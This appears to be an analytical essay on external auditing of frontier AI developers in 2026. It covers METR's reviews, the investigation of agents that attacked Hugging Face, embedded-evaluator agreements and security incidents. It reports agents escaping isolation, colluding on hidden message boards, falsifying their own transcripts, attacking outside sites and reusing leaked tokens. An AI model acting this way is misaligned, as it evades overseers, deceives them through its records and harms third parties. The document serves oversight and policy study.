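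In the Opus 4.6 review, METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal whether a model pursues goals its developer does not want. METR (2026) thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some mild misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR recommended deeper investigation of test awareness and hidden misaligned reasoning.

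METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model on 5 February, so METR's agreement in March does not show that the case for release was as strong at launch.

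METR was more critical of the February section on automated research. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but METR objected that a reader could not establish this from Anthropic's argument.

For both the Opus 4.6 report and the February section, METR published an original review and a second one that covered Anthropic's expected revisions. METR (2026) included an appendix on how the two versions differed, which let readers see how its assessment changed along with Anthropic's text. METR recommended that readers use its first review of the Opus 4.6 report because it covers the document as Anthropic originally submitted it. OpenAI had prevented a similar comparison in the gpt-oss review by asking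 METR to remove its discussion of an earlier draft.

A reviewer can find weak reasoning, missing analysis and unjustified redactions, but is unlikely to learn about a failure that the developer has not noticed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. METR did not review that part of the report. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and a reviewer who read its documents during those months would probably have missed it too, because finding it would have required testing the classifiers or examining logs.

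These reviews also tend to come late. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, and METR's two reviews followed 67 and 83 days later. Together they covered two of the report's four threat models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the report, but had not done so when thezvi (2026) commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

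### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and describes in unusual detail how they carried out the investigation.

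OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

- which models took part, and how OpenAI was using them;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what they did, in sequence;
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether and how they collaborated;
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI had asked for the last of these investigations. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they went on to compromise more of its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

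OpenAI initially planned for two days on site. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and thought) that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, along with the full record of the message board late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

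OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August. This time they took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It had earlier chosen not to assemble a more complete set because this would take substantial extra time. It now assembled one and invited the investigators back for a third visit.

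By the end of the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered slightly over 90% of activity on the message board. The additional data changed their findings considerably. It showed that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, and would have missed it if they had stopped after the planned two days.

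The auditors found only small-scale, obvious falsification. They could not rule out subtler cases, because if an agent had falsified its transcript well, this would be hard to detect by reading it.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. By the third visit, it had raised the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold.

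### The missing model and the unreliable assistants

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible security measure, but it limited the investigators to studying what the model had already done. They could not test whether it would still attack if given different instructions or a solvable task.

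They also could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, which filled well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote on X that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

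GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because copies of it made up the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They spot-checked its work and argued that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the available time without AI.

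Some findings are therefore more reliable than others. The number of messages and the rough sequence of events are fairly well supported, because the investigators could check them against the message board and published timelines. The agents' motives are less certain. The Decoder had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal test solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. METR based this conclusion partly on an AI classification of 100 agents, in which about 60 were classed as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to inspect the classification carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

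### OpenAI's redactions

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had a similar right to redact information about themselves. METR used the same kind of redaction summary statement and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

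The private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some numbers, as well as some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR noted in the text that this context had been removed. It might have helped readers understand why the model behaved as it did, even if removing it made no difference to METR's answers to the seven questions.

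Drafts and comments went back and forth from 1 to 24 August, and METR published its report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI released its own. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. METR wrote that the investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

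### What METR had said such an investigation needs

METR published an outline for investigations of this kind on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wanted independent researchers to establish what had happened and then trace the behaviour to its causes in training. The next table compares the outline, as The Decoder described it, with what the investigators had in August.

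| Part of the investigation | METR's July outline | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | All of them, to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | No access to the main model |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A bit over 90% of message-board activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Nine researchers |
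| Searching training data for similar incidents | Yes | Out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to find the cause | Helpful for a more thorough investigation | Out of scope |
| Willingness to do worse harm in other circumstances | Yes | Out of scope |
| Whether the planned fixes address the cause | Yes | Out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site, within four weeks |

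The investigation matched the outline most closely on transcripts and interviews, but it did not cover causes in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed instructions from other agents on the message board. The investigators could not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope.

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report fits that description. METR called it an excellent precedent. Mother Jones was less impressed and wrote that it was "not exactly a complete study". That is fair as a description of the scope, though METR had titled the report a "brief" investigation and listed most of the gaps itself. A fuller investigation of causes would still have been possible afterwards, but by late November this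 was the only external investigation of the incident, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law either. OpenAI had invited the investigators voluntarily and could have held them to the original two days. The investigators' best leverage was their draft, which showed that they were prepared to tell readers that most of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

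## Agreements for evaluators working inside companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

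It is hard to give an evaluator both broad access and the freedom to publish. Employees see a great deal of confidential material but can publish almost none of it, while an evaluator that only queries a public model can publish what it likes but sees very little. An embedded evaluator would have an employee's access and an outsider's freedom to publish. The more it sees, the more a rival could learn from its report, so broader access gives the developer a stronger reason to control the text.

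Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for working inside a company. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before any release, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. A misaligned model in internal use might also corrupt its successor, and much of the danger depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns, however, that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

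### OpenAI's principles and Anthropic's first evaluator

On 22 September, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted outside assessors to do. Its author, Lama Ahmad, leads the company's work with external safety experts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the document depends on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. "Our monitor stops agents from stealing model weights" would be too vague unless OpenAI also named the models and the kinds of attempt it meant. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must also state the remaining risk.

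OpenAI proposed four areas of work:

- safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release, including whether staff followed the conditions in them;
- safeguards, which assessors would try to defeat with grey-box access;
- capabilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and self-improvement;
- critical incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, an Italian summary of the document, lists several of its principles. The company and the assessor should define and agree on each evaluation request. Assessors should be competent, independent and transparent in their methods. Access should be proportionate, stay within legal and security limits, and respect intellectual property. OpenAI expected several evaluations to run in parallel, some for weeks or months.

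"Proportionate" access is a weaker promise than "employee-like" access, and OpenAI published the proportionate standard only ten days after Altman's pledge. Proportionate access gives an evaluator what it needs to answer an agreed question. If that question is narrow, the access will be too, even if the company follows the principle fully, so the negotiation over scope largely determines how much access the evaluator gets.

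In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings.

### The negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that reports could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take information to rivals. One person said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and both companies disputed parts of it.

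Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it.

A right to comment would be enough for Anthropic to point out any mistakes by a firm new to its systems, such as misreading a log or taking a test environment for a real one. The right to approve also lets Anthropic block a correct report, and it gives a new firm an incentive to write agreeable reports until it counts as established. Reuters does not say whether Faculty counts as new or established. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, Anthropic's first embedded assessment will fall under the stricter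 terms, despite Amodei's pledge.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This would be an improvement on the arrangement in June 2026, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol.

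The size of the improvement depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information included the outputs of any model not yet public. An embedded evaluator studies mostly unreleased models, so under that definition OpenAI could redact almost everything the evaluator observed. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies and evaluators argue because the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

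Developers can also influence a report without removing anything from it. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by its findings.

To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators discussed having company employees observe embedded teams. They also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluation organisation could comply by keeping separate teams if this rule applied only to individual people. Applying it to whole organisations would prevent METR from repeating the best example so far of a common procedure, in which it ran the same exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month.

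### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

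The agreements use the terms "reinforcement learning" and "post-training". In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves.

The table combines details from thezvi, ITPro, Mother Jones and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. "Not given" means none of these accounts includes the term.

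| Evaluator | Question | Length | Materials | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly undermine their developer's control, and would OpenAI detect it? | Four months, with six people | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data, reinforcement learning results with reasoning and rewards, monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
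| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests and monitors miss? | Not given | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Not given | Not given |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected released and unreleased models, the evaluations and their results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results on internal-only models |
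| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about unwanted behaviour during training? | Not given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not given | Some findings as the work progresses; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI has also stated a general rule that all four can publish their findings after it redacts confidential information. NPR reported this in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio.

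The clearest improvement over earlier audits is that evaluators have more time. Apollo's six researchers will put in 24 person-months if they work full time for four months, whereas the Hugging Face investigation had three people on site for six days. Transluce's six weeks, or about 30 working days, also exceed the 20 that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary.

OpenAI also agreed to give Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power to run their own experiments, in addition to checking OpenAI's.

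Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know about the offer. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose conflicts of interest.

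### From scope to publication

An embedded assessment begins with an agreement on scope. For Apollo, OpenAI divided the question into four claims that Apollo will assess in two stages:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert control;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

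Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News. Within those limits, OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but that promise will be difficult to enforce. For example, the details of how OpenAI rewards a model in training may be both a valuable trade secret and the best evidence that training encouraged deception. If OpenAI withheld them, Apollo could not easily tell whether the reason was to protect the trade secret or to hide the evidence.

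OpenAI limited the first phase of METR's work to one reinforcement learning run, but METR can set its own priorities within that run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. This avoids a problem from the Hugging Face investigation, where the investigators started with transcripts that OpenAI had selected. But METR may still be unable to tell whether behaviour in this run is typical of OpenAI's other runs.

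OpenAI can also approve each member of an evaluator's team in many cases, according to Mother Jones. A company has reason to check anyone who will handle its secrets, but the same power would let it exclude a researcher who had criticised it.

In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also make it harder for an evaluator to ask colleagues for a second opinion, or for an employee to approach the evaluator unnoticed.

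OpenAI's September principles give it time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, and allow it to ask for redactions. The delay is sensible when the finding is a working method of evading a monitor, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. It also means readers may learn about a system that no longer exists. METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring exercise on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. By then, OpenAI had told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

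The terms for that summary were stricter than those Apollo later obtained. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. For the Hugging Face report, which covered events from the same summer, OpenAI agreed that METR could tell readers about redactions. The two agreements were made within a few weeks of each other.

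In its embedded evaluation pilot, Apollo Research can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from assessing those conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Each of the pilot's two reports will also list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may learn that Apollo found a serious problem and that OpenAI removed the evidence, but be unable to judge how strong that evidence was.

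### When an employee tells Apollo something

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation (an official statement confirming the information) or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell the Apollo team that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week while its staff used an unreleased model. This would matter for Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because nobody would have been watching for attempts that week.

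If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact and the engineer approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. The engineer therefore cannot raise the matter in confidence. An approved engineer can explain what happened, but Apollo still can't publish it on the engineer's word.

Apollo then has two options. If the model and the week are within the agreed scope, it could look for the gap in OpenAI's monitoring records. If they show no activity for that week, Apollo has its own evidence and can report the gap, though OpenAI may ask to redact the records. If the model or the week is out of scope, Apollo needs OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off.

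If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It might write that OpenAI declined to attest to information relevant to whether its monitoring was complete, so Apollo could not confirm the third claim. It apparently could not write that an engineer had said the monitor was off. Readers would know something was missing, but not whether it was a week without monitoring or a minor disagreement about dates.

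The rule has some advantages. Employees can be wrong, and an official statement is stronger evidence than one person's memory. The company would also have to answer for the statement if it later proved false. The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether to attest to facts that may embarrass it. Refusing does it little harm if readers cannot tell what it refused to confirm.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. The three were ostensibly dismissed for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi did not judge whether this was justified, but warned that the dismissals could have a chilling effect on employees. That is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds,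 because employees may not know in advance which disclosures to an evaluator the company will consider improper.

The three also criticised the November agreements. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired both of them, which gave them reason to be critical, but Balesni's account fits Reuters' reporting on the negotiations.

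### How the terms compare with an employee's access

In October, a month before OpenAI signed, METR published its own proposal for assessing loss of control. It said evaluators who run independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools, but would not normally include systems unrelated to the research, such as the customer database.

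According to METR, the October proposal covers three subjects. The alignment part describes how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and how to check whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. The control part concerns whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The third part concerns how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

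OpenAI's agreement with METR covers part of this. The alignment assessment examines one training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. One run may be an informative place to start, particularly the largest, but an evaluator that studied incidents across the company could examine whether they had common causes. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the same week, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. On control, METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. The agreement does not include METR's third subject.

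Critics focused on everyday access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator that can read staff discussions may find problems it would not have thought to raise with a list of approved contacts. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evidence of falsified transcripts emerged only after OpenAI supplied far more material than it had first selected.

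OpenAI also has good reasons to keep outsiders out of its Slack. Staff use it to discuss customers, unannounced products and one another, and much of this has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could give evaluators access only to the channels on training and monitoring, or let them search Slack under supervision, though either would take more work than a ban.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each evaluator. Some of the differences make sense, since Goodfire needs to see the activity inside a network, while Transluce needs the tests and their results. OpenAI had said in September that it expected several assessors to assess different parts of its safety cases. But differences in expertise alone do not explain why Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models while Apollo is preparing public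 reports on work that includes unreleased models.

thezvi identified a gap in the combined scope. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had invited that question in September, when it asked assessors to examine whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. He still welcomed the agreements as credible work that nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange.

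OpenAI responded in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist. It said it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Ahmad wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards reasonably explains starting with pilots and the differences between the four agreements, but not why the terms fall short of a pledge Altman made when there were no standards either.

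Evaluators had also published minimum conditions in September, in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Apollo's agreement partly meets the first demand, since OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The November agreements provide much less access than the letter calls for. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies could use their control over access as leverage over what evaluators report. An evaluator that hopes for a second, broader assessment, as METR and Transluce do, could lose that chance by publishing a harsh first report.

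### Apollo's complaint about the pilot

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI took the work to concern only "one part of one model's training". In November, Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. The two statements are compatible if Apollo accepted limited terms in the hope that OpenAI would interpret them generously. Apollo and OpenAI may also disagree about how much of the work belongs to the first of the two stages. The article includes no response from OpenAI to Meinke's remark.

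The complaint matters because three of the four claims Apollo is testing are negative, such as the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One well-documented attempt would refute this claim, even if Apollo found it in a small part of the data. But if Apollo finds no attempts, how much that shows depends on how thorough the search was. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could report a problem in that part of the training with some confidence, but it could say very little about how the company's models behave elsewhere. Researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

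## Why developers and evaluators agree to different terms

OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 gave each evaluator different terms, and terms differ even more between companies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, sent companies a questionnaire asking how outsiders had tested a recent model before release. xAI answered that it had commissioned no such testing, while OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI said they had and described their terms.

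| Question | Zhipu AI | OpenAI, on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest access given | A version with the safety filters off | A version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests |
| Longest continuous access | Over three weeks | Over two weeks |
| Limits on queries | None | Higher than the public's, but capped |
| Storage of evaluators' queries | Would ask the evaluators first | None on request, if technically feasible |
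| Publication | Four arrangements, from free publication to reports that Zhipu reviews and may redact | Free for tests of the released model; OpenAI's approval for results from before release |

Zhipu's terms look more generous than OpenAI's in most rows. But Zhipu may have been describing plans, since it wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators, whom it preferred not to name. Both companies were reporting on themselves to an organisation that publishes the answers, so they had a reason to appear careful. The questions on external testing did not cover companies' reasons for choosing their terms. Evidence about those reasons comes from expert workshops, company statements and funding records, and most of the people who provided it have a stake in the answer.

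### Trade secrets

When evaluators ask how a company trained its model, they are asking about part of its competitive advantage. METR sorts the company data it holds into four categories, the most sensitive of which covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Evaluators therefore have to guard information about incidents as closely as training methods, even though incidents are among the best evidence that a model is dangerous.

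*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out the developers' side. It describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or are considering. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and protecting training data and model weights.

Developers have some reason to fear theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models. But he was an insider, and the paper includes no case of an evaluator passing a developer's secrets to a rival.

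Secrecy mainly restricts access and reporting, but it also narrows scope when a developer keeps questions about training out of an audit. A common standard could limit what a developer may remove from a report, although training methods would remain just as valuable to competitors. Anthropic has already accepted such a limit for METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. SecureBio, in a lower tier of the same programme, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

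### Security and the access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and the security industry, mostly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. Both developers and evaluators had an interest in the result, because developers benefit if deep access looks risky and evaluators benefit if it looks manageable.

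The paper's main product is a matrix. Its rows are eight kinds of access, from querying a model to reaching the computers it runs on. Its columns are seven security risks, such as model theft and stolen passwords, plus "weaponisation", the real-world harm that may follow. Most cells describe what could go wrong and rate how much the access contributes to it. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker significantly, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

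To find out whether a model detects that it is being tested, an evaluator needs to read the model's internals, which the matrix rates as a high risk for model theft. Anyone who can read all the weights, including an outsider who has stolen an evaluator's password, can make a copy that works as well as the original. The matrix rates querying as a medium risk because an attacker who can only query the model would have to train an imitation on its answers.

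The paper then lists controls against theft. The developer can keep the weights in a sealed computing environment that no file can leave. The developer and evaluator can allow access only for the agreed evaluation, log each session and screen the staff involved. Their contract can also require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards. In this example, the evaluator would run its analysis inside the sealed environment and take away only the results.

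The rating would still be high because the matrix does not separately rate the risk that remains after these controls. It also gives a single rating to reading a few selected activations and reading every weight, although a few activations would be of little use to a thief. A developer could therefore cite this cell to refuse a fairly safe request. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their closest real example is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

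### Models that broke out of their tests

In the most serious known security failures in outside testing in 2026, Claude models got into the computer systems of real organisations during hacking evaluations. Anthropic disclosed the three incidents on 30 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in a third-party evaluation environment, which let the models reach the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic's first account, and the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had removed its usual filters and monitoring for the tests, but the models still had their safety training.

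Irregular made a similar mistake with OpenAI's models and told the company on 29 July, according to OpenAI. The models had to find hidden information by hacking a simulated environment. They were supposed to have no internet access but did, and the invented name of one target matched a real domain. The model then exploited a real website, which it mistook for part of the test, according to OpenAI's post as quoted in Willison (2026).

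The UK AI Security Institute intentionally allowed internet access. CyberScoop reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts with GitHub access tokens that another agent had left behind. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It halted internal evaluations briefly and paused external evaluations of pre-release models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. It had resumed the external evaluations by 31 August with new safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the safeguards were accompanied by new rules for third-party testers and planned changes to containment and monitoring. OpenAI said it would review its procedures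 for outside tests, especially the riskier ones, and assess evaluators' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a test. The UK institute also changed its protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

Anthropic's pause affected what outside evaluators of its unreleased models' hacking skills could test and when, even if they had made no mistake. The incidents also give developers a reason to refuse tests in which a model has internet access and no safeguards. Some evaluators need such tests to see what an attacker could do with the model.

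The RUSI matrix would have done little to prevent these incidents. Hurel and colleagues concentrate on human attackers and accidents, and mostly set aside models that misbehave on their own. For access to tools and networks, they rate only the risks of hidden instructions in outside content and back doors that outlast the evaluation. The matrix has no rating for a model that breaks into someone else's website.

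### METR's two security incidents

Evaluators are also targets for ordinary criminals. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In one, in March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material put a dashboard for AI agents online, and a flaw in its AI-written code left it open to the public for several days. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal the key it used to access a developer's public models, then used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. Because the developer had given METR free credits, METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and it could not cap spending on the key.

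In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its unpublished evaluation data while attackers were probing its systems. The database was supposed to hold data only on public models, but it also held some on more sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw, and it believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

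METR needs developers to trust it, so it has an interest in making its post reassuring. It showed the post to several of the companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. Still, the post includes many embarrassing details, and few other evaluators have published anything comparable.

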